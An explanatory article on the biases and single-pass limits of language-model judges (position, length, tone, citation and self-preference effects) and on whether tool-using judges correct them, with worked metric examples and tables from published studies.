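# Biases and single-pass reasoning in language-model judges, and whether tool-augmented verification corrects them

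## What a language-model judge does and how its mistakes are measured

A language-model judge is a large language model that scores, ranks, or passes or fails the output of another model. Researchers usually call this practice "LLM-as-a-Judge", and it is now routine. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point to hundreds of documented deployments in industry. Judges make mistakes, some of which follow a pattern. A judge may change its verdict because two answers swapped places in the prompt, or it may pass work whose central claim is false. One proposed remedy is to give the judge tools so that it can run code, search the web or open files before it decides. Whether this works depends on the type of mistake and how mistakes are counted.

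### Why models grade other models

People were the original graders of generated text, and their judgments remain the reference. Anthropic's guide for developers calls human grading the most capable method. But people are slow and expensive and they disagree with one another, which makes it hard to rely on them when a developer needs a steady supply of grades during training. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, note that such metrics do badly on open-ended tasks. For example, "The film bored me" and "I found the movie dull" mean much the same thing but share only the word "the". A language model can recognise that the two sentences agree. It can also follow a rubric (a written list of criteria) and grade many thousands of outputs quickly.

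Developers use the verdicts to rank models on benchmarks and leaderboards, to choose which machine-written examples to keep as training data, and to provide rewards in reinforcement learning. Errors matter more in the last use. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) warns that training on a judge's verdicts can reinforce its systematic errors, whereas on a leaderboard the same errors would only misplace a model.

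Judges now also grade AI agents, systems that work through a task in many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that agents are harder to evaluate because they call tools, change the state of their environment and adapt to intermediate results. The judge may receive the agent's trajectory (the record of its actions, tool results and final answer), which can be very long.

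Judging comes in two main formats. In pointwise judging, the judge grades one answer at a time, with a score such as 7 out of 10 or a verdict such as "pass". In pairwise judging, it chooses the better of two answers. A pairwise win doesn't by itself show that the judge found much of a difference between the answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models compare pairs of strong answers to 29 questions and also grade each answer separately on a 10-point scale. The average gap between the grades was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, but both judges still picked winners in the pairwise format.

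### One reading, or a series of checks

Single-pass judging means reaching a verdict in one model call, from the supplied text alone, with no outside check. The later, revised version of the January 2026 survey by You and colleagues writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item under evaluation, C is the supplied context (the task, a rubric, perhaps a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. A reasoning judge, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before its verdict but has no tools, still fits this formula, because it reasons only from x, C and what the model already knows.

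A tool-using judge runs checks before giving its verdict, and the survey describes this process as a loop. The judge starts in a state s₀ that holds the item and the context. At step t it chooses an action, aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ), where the policy π is its rule for choosing what to check next. It receives an observation, oₜ = Ω(aₜ), and updates its state, sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ). After the last step, n, it turns the accumulated state into a verdict, ŷ = g(sₙ). The policy can be a fixed script or depend on what the judge has found so far.

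Suppose a model submits a Python function to sort a list, and its one working line is `return sorted(set(items))`. Converting a list to a set discards duplicates, so the function turns [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. A single-pass judge receives the code as x and, as C, the instruction that the function must return every element in ascending order. It gives its verdict from reading the code. It may well catch the fault, provided it takes into account both what a set does and the possibility of repeated elements. It may also pass the function because the code contains the word "sorted".

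A tool-using judge starts from the same text. Its first action might be to run the function on [3, 1, 2]. The observation is [1, 2, 3], which is correct, and the judge adds it to its state. Its second action is to run the function on [3, 1, 3]. The observation is [1, 3], so the state now contains a counterexample and the judge fails the function. If the judge had stopped after the first test, it would have passed a faulty function and could have cited a successful test in support. The loop helps only if the policy selects a check that exposes the fault and the judge reads the result correctly.

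In this example, the text contained everything needed to find the fault, and the tool only made it easier to notice. But if an agent reports that it sorted a list and saved it to a file, a judge can't tell from the report alone whether the file exists. You et al. describe two kinds of missing information: facts about the environment that the supplied text doesn't record, such as the contents of a database, and facts about the world that the judge doesn't know, such as the current recommended dose of a drug.

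The survey's term, Agent-as-a-Judge, covers somewhat more than tool use. It includes setups in which several models criticise one another's findings and then reassess. It excludes panels whose members each give an overall score and then vote, because no member checks anything specific. A judge that runs a fixed set of tests before every verdict qualifies, even though it doesn't choose the tests.

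### Random error and bias

A judge may give two different verdicts when it reads the same item twice. Yagubyan measured this by repeating each pairwise comparison 50 times and computing a flip rate, the share of trials that went against the majority verdict. The average was 13.6 per cent, but the rate varied widely between questions. Each judge never flipped on roughly a third of the questions and had a flip rate above 20 per cent on eight of the 29. The study is small, and its pairs were chosen to be close in quality, so verdicts on ordinary comparisons may be steadier. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of the flipping may be a reaction to order rather than chance.

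Asking a judge the same question several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random error. In Yagubyan's data, 11 trials were enough, on average, for the majority to match the 50-trial verdict with 95 per cent probability. Repetition cannot remove an error that the votes share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared the actual accuracy of juries of similar judges with the accuracy predicted if their errors were independent. The prediction was typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points on two benchmarks, but by less than one point once the calculation allowed for correlated errors.

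A shared, directional error of this kind is a bias. The simplest case is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) observes that researchers usually detect bias from outside the model, by changing a feature of the input and recording how the output changes. If the feature is unrelated to quality, any systematic change in the verdicts is bias.

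A judge can be very consistent and still badly biased. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would repeat its verdicts perfectly but be useless. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that scored above 0.95 on test-retest reliability, a measure of how well a judge agrees with itself when it sees the same items again. Every pair was shown in both orders, so each position should have won half the time, but Qwen 3 8B's choices split about 69 to 31 between the two positions.

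A judge's mistakes on single items also distort the reported totals, even when the mistakes look haphazard. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the effect for a judge that marks answers correct or incorrect. The expected pass rate is (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀), where θ is the true share of correct answers, q₁ is the judge's sensitivity (the probability that it passes a correct answer) and q₀ is its specificity (the probability that it fails an incorrect one).

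They consider a judge that wrongly fails 10 per cent of correct answers and wrongly passes 30 per cent of incorrect ones. By the formula, a model that is right half the time gets a pass rate of 60 per cent, and a model that is right 90 per cent of the time gets 84 per cent. The judge overstates the weaker model's accuracy and understates the stronger one's, which shrinks a 40-point gap to 24. Grading more answers reduces the variance but not this distortion, as *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out.

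Evaluators can solve the formula for θ after estimating q₀ and q₁ from a sample labelled by people. But if the judge errs at different rates for different models, for instance because it grades related models more leniently, a single correction for all of them is wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to justify any calibration they share across models.

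### Agreement with people and agreement with the truth

Identifying a judge's mistakes requires a reference to compare its verdicts with. Many studies use human preferences, which may be the best reference available for tone or helpfulness. Others use ground truth, a label that comes from the way the data were built, a deterministic test or expert agreement. The two can conflict on hard technical questions. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that crowdworkers short of time tend to favour the answer that sounds more plausible or is longer.

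Their benchmark uses programs, rather than human preference, to determine which answers are correct. They took difficult questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, had GPT-4o answer each one several times, and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This gave 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Because the same model wrote both answers, style offers little help in telling them apart.

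Testing judges only against human preferences can miss large differences in how often they pick the correct answer. Norman and colleagues ran the same judges on JudgeBench and on MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark with expert human preferences whose creators had found position and length biases in their own judge. On MT-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the human choice 84.8 per cent of the time and the older Llama 3.3 70B 84.1 per cent, but on JudgeBench they picked the correct answer 95.6 and 66.4 per cent of the time, respectively.

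### Accuracy, consistency and F1

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the label, is the most common measure, but studies don't all compute it the same way. Tan and colleagues show each pair twice, in both orders, and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. Under that rule, a judge that chose at random each time would score 25 per cent, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. If each pair were shown once, with the correct answer first half the time, both judges would score about 50 per cent.

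Some researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the chance agreement. With two equally common labels, 85 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues report about 85 per cent agreement for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench but a kappa of only 0.51, and they attribute the gap to chance. Chance can't explain the whole gap if the labels are balanced, as they say. Their agreement figure excludes items that human raters called ties and the kappa probably doesn't, so the two numbers seem to be calculated on different sets of items.

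Consistency is the share of items on which a verdict stays the same when it should. A consistency score means little unless the reader knows whether the experimenter changed the order of the answers, changed the wording of the prompt, or simply repeated the same prompt. Because it requires no labels, consistency is easy to measure and easy to mistake for accuracy.

F1 is useful when one kind of case is rare. Suppose a judge has to flag the faulty functions in a set of 100 sorting functions, 10 of which are faulty. It flags 12, and 6 of those are faulty. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 6/12 = 0.50. Its recall, the share of faulty functions that it catches, is 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60), or about 0.55. The judge's accuracy is 90 per cent, because it also correctly passes 84 sound functions. A second judge that passes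 everything without reading it also has an accuracy of 90 per cent, but its F1 is zero. F1 depends on which class is the target. If the task is to identify the sound functions, the first judge has an F1 of about 0.944 and the second has an F1 of about 0.947.

### Three claims about what goes wrong

Arguments for tool-using judges often start from a diagnosis of the single-pass kind. The January 2026 version of the survey by You and colleagues makes three claims:

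1. Judges are biased. They favour long answers, for example, or answers that resemble their own output.
2. They reason shallowly. A judge that has to weigh many criteria in one pass becomes overloaded and returns a coarse score.
3. They cannot verify. A single-pass judge goes by how correct an answer looks and has no means of checking it against the world.

The survey cites other work for these claims and doesn't test them itself. For bias, it cites a study by Wang and colleagues of whether language models are fair evaluators. For shallow reasoning, it cites HiMATE, a multi-agent system for grading translations, and for the lack of verification, a paper by Peng and colleagues that proposes a reward system with built-in correctness checks. The last two sources each introduce a new evaluator, which gave their authors some reason to emphasize the faults of existing ones. The claims may still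 be right, but they need evidence from other sources.

The three problems also call for different remedies. You and colleagues propose discussion among several agents to counter bias, breaking the evaluation into parts to counter overload, and tools to address the lack of verification. Tools should not be expected to fix bias or overload as well. A code interpreter can show that a function drops duplicates, but it is much less clear how it could help with a judge that prefers the longer of two correct essays. The revised version of the survey argues mainly that judges lack evidence, and its comparison of published scores found no uniform advantage for agentic judges.

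Experiments can distinguish errors caused by bias, shallow reasoning and missing evidence. If a judge is biased, its verdicts should shift when the order or length of the answers changes but their quality doesn't. If its reasoning is shallow, more reasoning over the same text should improve its verdicts, even without tools. If the text lacks the necessary evidence, more reasoning shouldn't help much, but an observation that supplies it should.

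## Verdicts that change with the order, length or style of answers

Position bias is the easiest of a judge's biases to measure, because an evaluator only has to swap two answers and check whether the same one still wins. Evaluators test for length, authority and tone biases in the same way, by changing those features instead of the order and checking whether the verdict changes.

### The order-swap test

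Two studies from 2023 established position bias as a problem. Zheng and colleagues, who created MT-Bench, reported it and also described judges that favoured their own answers, which the next section covers. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, by Wang and colleagues, found that judges tended to favour the answer shown first, and proposed judging each pair in both orders and calibrating the scores.

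The evaluator gives the judge a question with answer X first and answer Y second, and records the winner. In a separate call with the same instructions, the evaluator puts Y first and X second. The evaluator then matches each verdict to the answer that was in the chosen position. A judge that picks "first" and then "second" has chosen X both times, but one that picks "first" twice has chosen X and then Y, so one of its verdicts is wrong if one answer is better.

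Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders, and each pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer. In 70 pairs the same answer wins twice, and in 63 of those it is the correct one. In 24 pairs the first-shown answer wins both times, and in 6 the second-shown answer does. The same results give four different scores:

- Consistency is 70 per cent.
- Average accuracy in a single order is 78 per cent. The judge is right in both orders on 63 pairs and in exactly one order on the other 30 unstable pairs, which gives (63 + 15) / 100.
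- Accuracy on the consistent verdicts is 63/70, or 90 per cent.
- Accuracy under the JudgeBench rule, which counts contradictory verdicts as wrong, is 63 per cent.

The 24 to 6 split shows which position the judge favors. If its choices on the 30 unstable pairs had been random, each position would have won about equally often. Some of the 30 may still be due to random error rather than bias.

Swapping the order of the answers exposes the 30 unstable verdicts, which the evaluator can then discard, count as ties or pass to a person. It doesn't expose the 7 pairs in which the wrong answer won in both orders. The judge may not have known the right answer, or it may have favored the wrong one for its length or formatting, which swapping doesn't change. Without labels, the evaluator can't tell these 7 verdicts from the 63 correct ones.

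### Order effects in judging code

Code is a good place to measure these biases because unit tests can establish which answer is correct. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested two small open Qwen models as judges on 5,352 pairs from an existing benchmark, CodeJudgeBench. The judge had to pick the working program, the successful repair or the correct unit test. Each model was run with the correct answer first and again with it second. The averages in the last column are calculated from their figures.

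| Judge and task | Correct answer first (%) | Correct answer second (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, writing code | 67.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, repairing code | 74.4 | 79.8 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, writing tests | 58.4 | 71.1 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, writing code | 61.0 | 44.3 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, repairing code | 67.4 | 49.3 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, writing tests | 62.4 | 38.0 | 50.2 |

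Although the two judges come from the same family, Qwen3-4B does better when the correct answer comes second and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B does better when it comes first, so any fixed order would favour one of them. If the correct answer always came first, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B would score 62 per cent on the test-writing task, but its average over both orders is at chance level. Zhao and colleagues tested their third judge, a GPT model, only with the correct answer first. It scored between 77 and 83 per cent, but those figures don't show how much position affected the result.

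The Qwen3-4B results need some caution because the model returned a usable verdict on only about 44 per cent of items, often because it kept writing until it reached the length limit. The accuracy figures exclude the rest, so the two columns may cover somewhat different pairs. Both models are also very small by the standards of 2026.

### Extending the test to length, authority and tone

Ye and colleagues (2025) applied the same plan to twelve biases in CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases). Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) reran nine of the CALM tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. As they describe the tests, the judge first compares two answers, one known to be better, and then sees the same pair again with one change.

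In five of the nine tests, a template changes how the answers are presented but not their wording. It may swap their order, replace "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with the names of real models, or add a sentence claiming that 90 per cent of people prefer the worse answer. For the other four, GPT-4-Turbo edited one of the answers. It padded the answer with redundant phrases, gave it an emotional tone, added an invented citation, or made the reasoning wrong while keeping the conclusion. The angry version of an answer to a sum about the prices of two cars opens with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" and reaches the same total as the original.

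CALM's main measure is the robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. A higher rate is better for most of the tests, but not for broken reasoning, where the judge ought to change its verdict. A judge that hardly uses the evidence will also be very stable. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) tested judges of answers about images by replacing the image with a black square, and GPT-5.1 lowered its scores by an average of only about 19 per cent of the possible reduction.

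The robustness rate measures how often a judge's verdict stays the same after an edit, whether or not the verdict is right. If a judge picks the wrong answer because it can't do the arithmetic, and picks it again after the edit, the verdict counts as robust. A switch from the wrong answer to the right one lowers the rate. A low rate also doesn't show that bias caused the changes.

Bias can make a judge more consistent. Zhao and colleagues added a note to the prompt describing the first answer as confident and constructive in tone and the second as hesitant and somewhat negative, but left the code unchanged. On the code-writing task, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's accuracy rose from 61 to 93 per cent when the first answer was correct and fell from 44 to 8 per cent when it was wrong. The judge therefore chose the answer with the flattering note about 92 times in 100, whether or not that answer's code worked.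 The judge's agreement with itself on repeated runs rose from 59 to 86 per cent, because the note gave it something other than the code to base its choice on.

### Counting only verdicts that were right at first

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (March 2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues built a benchmark that tries to separate bias from error. When a judge fails to estimate quality because it lacks knowledge or reasons poorly, they count this as an error rather than a bias. By their definition, a judge that misses broken reasoning has made an error, although CALM lists this as a bias.

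The JudgeBiasBench benchmark covers twelve types of bias. Seven concern the surface of an answer: length, citations, attractive formatting, assertiveness, flattery of the user, emotional tone and specific-sounding detail. Two concern the context: a claim that a majority favors one answer, and a phrase between the answers that makes the second look like a correction of the first. The remaining three are position, gender and race.

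Zhou and colleagues began with pairs of answers that people had ranked. For the surface biases, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers, adding the surface feature to the worse one and removing it from the better one. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then discarded pairs in which the rewriting seemed to have reversed which answer was better. Two doctoral students checked 100 of the remaining rewrites and found that 97 kept the original order. The final set has 4,504 pairs.

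The score, which Zhou and colleagues call the bias sensitivity rate, is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit. If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right and 12 of those 80 go wrong once the bias is added, its rate is 15 per cent. The 20 pairs it got wrong from the start don't count, so poor initial accuracy alone can't raise the rate.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Authority | Tone | Position | All 12 types |
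|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 52.8 | 35.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 6.7 | 7.9 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 12.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 25.4 | 12.4 |

These are percentages of initially correct verdicts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that length, position and formatting are the most persistent problems. They also show that accuracy on clean data is a poor guide to bias. Two reward models (models that score each answer on its own, usually to train other models) were both right on 83 per cent of the original pairs, but one had a bias sensitivity rate of 11 per cent and the other 23 per cent.

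Counting only correct verdicts that flip can overstate bias, because an unsteady judge will lose some of them on any second reading. Zhou and colleagues therefore also count flips from wrong to right. The two counts should be about equal if the edits had no systematic effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of 93 verdicts, or 2 per cent of the total. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the counts are 1,087 and 118, a net loss of more than 21 per cent. The net figure could understate Claude's loss, because Gemini's filter kept only pairs whose better answer was still recognisable after the rewrite, which may have made some of them easier.

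The rate can also miss a bias altogether. If a judge chose the wrong answer because of its length before the edit, the rate excludes that pair. The position test moves the better answer from first to second place, so a judge that favours the second answer, as Qwen3-4B did on code, would pass it easily.

### Which biases have shrunk

Most of the models in JudgeBiasBench are at least a year old. In October 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o for comparison. They shuffled the order of the answers because CALM's data always put the better one first, which would make a judge that favors the first answer look more accurate than it is.

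Lukassen and colleagues also sent every original prompt twice to measure how often a verdict changes by chance. On a set of varied user questions, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9 per cent of its verdicts when it received the identical prompt again, and GPT-6.1 Sol changed about 2 per cent. The researchers subtract this rate from the rate of changes after an edit, and call the difference the excess. A judge that changed 12 per cent of its verdicts after an edit and 9 per cent after a repeat would have an excess of 3 percentage points. The researchers call an effect a bias only when the excess is reliably above 5 points.

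By this measure, position bias has nearly disappeared in the five new judges. The excess was 37 and 21 for the two older judges and at most 6 for the new ones, none of which met the threshold. The new judges also showed no bias towards answers that were said to have majority support or to come from a famous model.

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but all five new judges prefer unpadded ones and often reject the better answer when it is the padded one. This counts as a bias because the judges were instructed to ignore length, although a reader could reasonably prefer an answer without the redundant phrases.

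Tone and citations affect the new judges as much as the old ones. On mathematics and science questions, the padding and tone edits together lowered the five judges' accuracy from 94–98 per cent to 77–84 per cent. It isn't clear that all of this is bias. Both answers to each question in this set are correct, and one is better only because it is clearer and more coherent. An angry or fearful rewrite may well damage those qualities. Some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none, as one would expect if some had made the answer worse. The citations were also invented, and some were implausible, so marking an answer down for one may have been justified. Determining how much of the effect is bias would require human judgments of the edited answers or a test with real citations.

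Lukassen and colleagues also show that a cue's measured effect on accuracy depends heavily on which answer the evaluator attaches it to. They mainly tested eight typed decision models, which are language models adapted to return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The median model's accuracy rose from 66 to 81 per cent when the worse answer carried a fake citation, and fell to 41 per cent when the better answer did. The citation counted against the answer in both cases, but a benchmark that put citations only on worse answers would have recorded an improvement.

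CALM doesn't test whether attractive formatting sways a judge's verdicts. In JudgeBiasBench, susceptibility to such formatting was Claude 3.7 Sonnet's largest weakness. There are no comparable figures for the 2026 judges.

### Why irrelevant features sway a judge

Researchers have measured these biases far more thoroughly than they have explained them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models pick up preferences for certain styles and structures in pretraining and carry them into judging. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

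There is better evidence that irrelevant features matter most when a judge is unsure. Typed decision models make this easy to check because they report a probability. Across most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, cues changed 30 per cent of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 per cent of those above 0.9. The exceptions were emotional tone and citations on the better answer, which also overturned confident verdicts. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the probabilities behind two of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's verdicts. On an easy pair with the correct answer first, the judge was certain, and the note about a confident tone changed nothing. On a hard pair, the same note raised the probability of the correct first answer from about 0.01 to 0.71. Two pairs are weak evidence by themselves, but the study's accuracy figures for Qwen3-4B also tend to change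 more on hard items.

The way a judge delivers its verdict may matter too. All eight typed decision models have a position bias, including two built on Qwen3.8-27B, which has none when it works as an ordinary judge. A claimed majority swayed 6 in 100 of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26 and 27 in 100 for the two models built on it. The versions differ in training, request format and whether they write an explanation first, and Lukassen and colleagues can't say which difference is responsible.

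Such features also sway people, so judges may learn these biases from human preferences. Chen and colleagues (2024) found that fake references and rich formatting influence both human raters and models, while Saito and colleagues (2023) reported that judges favour long answers more than people do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked people and three recent models to rate how verbose other models' answers were. The judges' average ratings correlated with word count at 0.87 and the human averages at 0.44. However, the human averages were so noisy (a reliability of 0.31) that they could hardly have correlated with anything above about 0.56, so people may follow length nearly as closely as the judges do. Because the raters scored only verbosity, these results don't show whether they thought longer answers were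 better.

### What swapping, length control and training achieve

Telling a judge to ignore the order of the answers isn't enough to make its verdicts consistent. Every prompt in Lukassen and colleagues' study told the judge to disregard the answers' order and length and the assistants' names, but the older judges still changed many of their verdicts when the answers swapped places.

Judging in both orders does more. When a judge returns probabilities, the evaluator can average the two results, which cancels any constant advantage of a position because each answer has occupied both places. For the typed decision models, this changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points and doubled the cost. The gain was probably modest because many unstable pairs are close calls, and an averaged verdict on a close call can still be wrong. For a 2026 judge with almost no position bias, a second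 reading in the other order may be more useful for flagging close pairs than for correcting verdicts.

Length control adjusts a model's overall win rate but leaves individual verdicts unchanged. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. Its length-controlled version (Dubois et al., 2024) estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. This stops a developer from climbing the ranking just by making a model's answers longer, but it can take away credit that a long answer deserves for containing more. The adjustment also depends on the judge, so one fitted to a judge that rewards padding would be wrong for the judges of 2026, which penalize it.

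Training can make a judge less sensitive to these biases. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers that sounded plausible and had one of the biasing features, such as great confidence. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct verdict. Its bias sensitivity rate fell from 26.9 to 10.8 per cent. The same training without the extra answers lowered it only to 20.7 per cent, so those answers account for about 10 percentage points of the improvement.

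On four general benchmarks for judges, the model trained with the special examples scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower than the one trained without them. Using four times as many of these examples didn't reduce bias any further, and agreement with the labels fell by more than 7 points on one of the four benchmarks.

The training may also have overcorrected. It left the judge's accuracy on the original pairs at 72 per cent but raised its accuracy on the edited pairs from 61 to 77 per cent. Adding a misleading feature shouldn't make a pair easier to judge. But in the training data and most of the benchmark, the worse answer has the feature, so a judge could score well by learning to distrust confident or well-formatted answers. To test whether this happened, Zhou and colleagues would need to add the same features to the better answer, as Lukassen and colleagues did with citations and padding.

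## Preference for answers written by the judge or its model family

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. It is harder to test than position bias because changing the author of an answer usually changes the answer too. A judge that picks its own answer may be biased, or it may have written the better answer. Most research on self-preference tries to separate these two possibilities.

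### Recognising and favouring one's own summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. They took 2,000 news articles with human-written summaries and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise them. Each model then compared one of its own summaries with one by a person or another model. It had to choose the better summary in one test and identify its own in another. The score was the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of presentation.

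GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5 per cent of the time. For any two models, the self-preference scores added up to more than 1, so each model rated its own summaries higher than the other model rated them. They can't both be right, but the scores don't show which is biased. The weaker judges were also very inconsistent. Llama 2 reversed its preference on 89 per cent of pairs when the order of the summaries changed.

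The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After 500 examples, both were right more than 90 per cent of the time, and their self-preference had risen roughly in line with their self-recognition. As controls, the researchers trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, to always answer "1", or to answer at random. These copies showed the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference. Better writing does not explain the rise in self-preference, because judges slightly preferred the summaries the models wrote before training.

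Panickssery and colleagues present this as evidence for a causal link, not proof. They had no human ratings of the summaries, so they couldn't measure how much of the preference was deserved. The effect of training also has a simpler possible explanation. Both tests ask the model to pick one of two summaries, so a model that has learned to pick its own in one test may do the same in the other, even if recognition has no effect on how it assesses quality.

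### Favouring familiar text

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that judges favour text to which they assign high probability. They measure this probability using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word). A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model, because the model mostly generates tokens to which it assigns high probability.

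The study compared the judges' choices with human votes on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. For four of the six models whose perplexities could be calculated, the choices depended on perplexity more strongly than people's did. When the difference in perplexity was the same, these four chose the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the one more familiar to them, about equally often whether or not they had written it. This suggests that familiarity affects their choices more than authorship does.

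GPT-4, whose perplexities weren't available, showed the strongest self-preference. It agreed with people 94.5 per cent of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5 per cent of the time when they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues take the difference, 0.52, as the size of the bias. That is probably too high. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons. Many of the 278 exceptions may therefore have been close calls on which an unrelated judge would also have chosen GPT-4's answer.

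### When the judge's own answer is better

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 150 questions, and exactly one answer to each question is correct.

| | Judge picks its own | Judge picks the other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer correct | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Other answer correct | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 102 | 48 | 150 |

The judge picks its own answer in 102 of the 150 comparisons, or 68 per cent. A perfect judge would have picked it in 60 per cent, so the 68 per cent figure alone does not show heavy self-preference. In the 60 pairs where the other answer is correct, the judge wrongly picks its own 18 times, or 30 per cent of the time.

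Even the 30 per cent may overstate self-preference, because some of those pairs may be hard for any judge. If an unrelated judge picks the same wrong answers in 12 of the 60 pairs, or 20 per cent, the excess is 10 percentage points. Part of that excess may arise because a model that made an algebra error when answering makes the same error when judging, and would then accept the wrong answer whoever wrote it.

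Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, calculated rates of this kind on mathematics, factual and programming questions with known answers. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that answered more questions correctly were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. When only one of the two answers was correct and the largest Qwen and Llama models picked their own, they were right about 95 to 97 per cent of the time in mathematics and 81 to 89 per cent of the time on the other tasks. The corresponding figure in the example is 84/102, or 82 per cent.

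Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models' preference for their own answers is mostly legitimate. But this measure favours strong models regardless of how well they judge. In the example, a judge that always picked its own answer would be right 60 per cent of the time. If its answer were the correct one in 95 per cent of the pairs, it would be right 95 per cent of the time without any ability to judge.

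The rate of errors in the judge's own favour doesn't have this problem. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it chose its own answer 86 per cent of the time in mathematics and 73 per cent on factual questions. Stronger models tended to have higher rates. However, the questions a strong model gets wrong are mostly hard, and Chen and colleagues don't subtract the error rate of an unrelated judge on the same pairs. Doing so may lower the rates considerably, since a 2026 paper by Roytburg and colleagues, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, attributes almost 90 per cent of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing hard questions.

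### Comparing answers of equal quality

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so researchers need another measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses the verdicts of three other models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) instead uses answers that are about equally good. In that study, 20 models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other.

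Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones in both orders. Bias here is the share of pairs in which a model chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline from pairs of other models' answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1 per cent of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3 per cent, against a baseline of 42.2, a bias of −22.9 points. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference.

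The baseline that Yang and colleagues define can't remove general preferences for style, although they say it does. It uses pairs of answers from other models and counts how often the judge picks a designated answer in both orders, with each answer in a pair designated once. The result is therefore half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent, whatever style it prefers. This corrects for inconsistent judges, but if LongCat prefers answers with many headings and also writes that way, the measure will record that preference as self-preference. Similarly, Claude's negative score could mean that it prefers a style other than its own.

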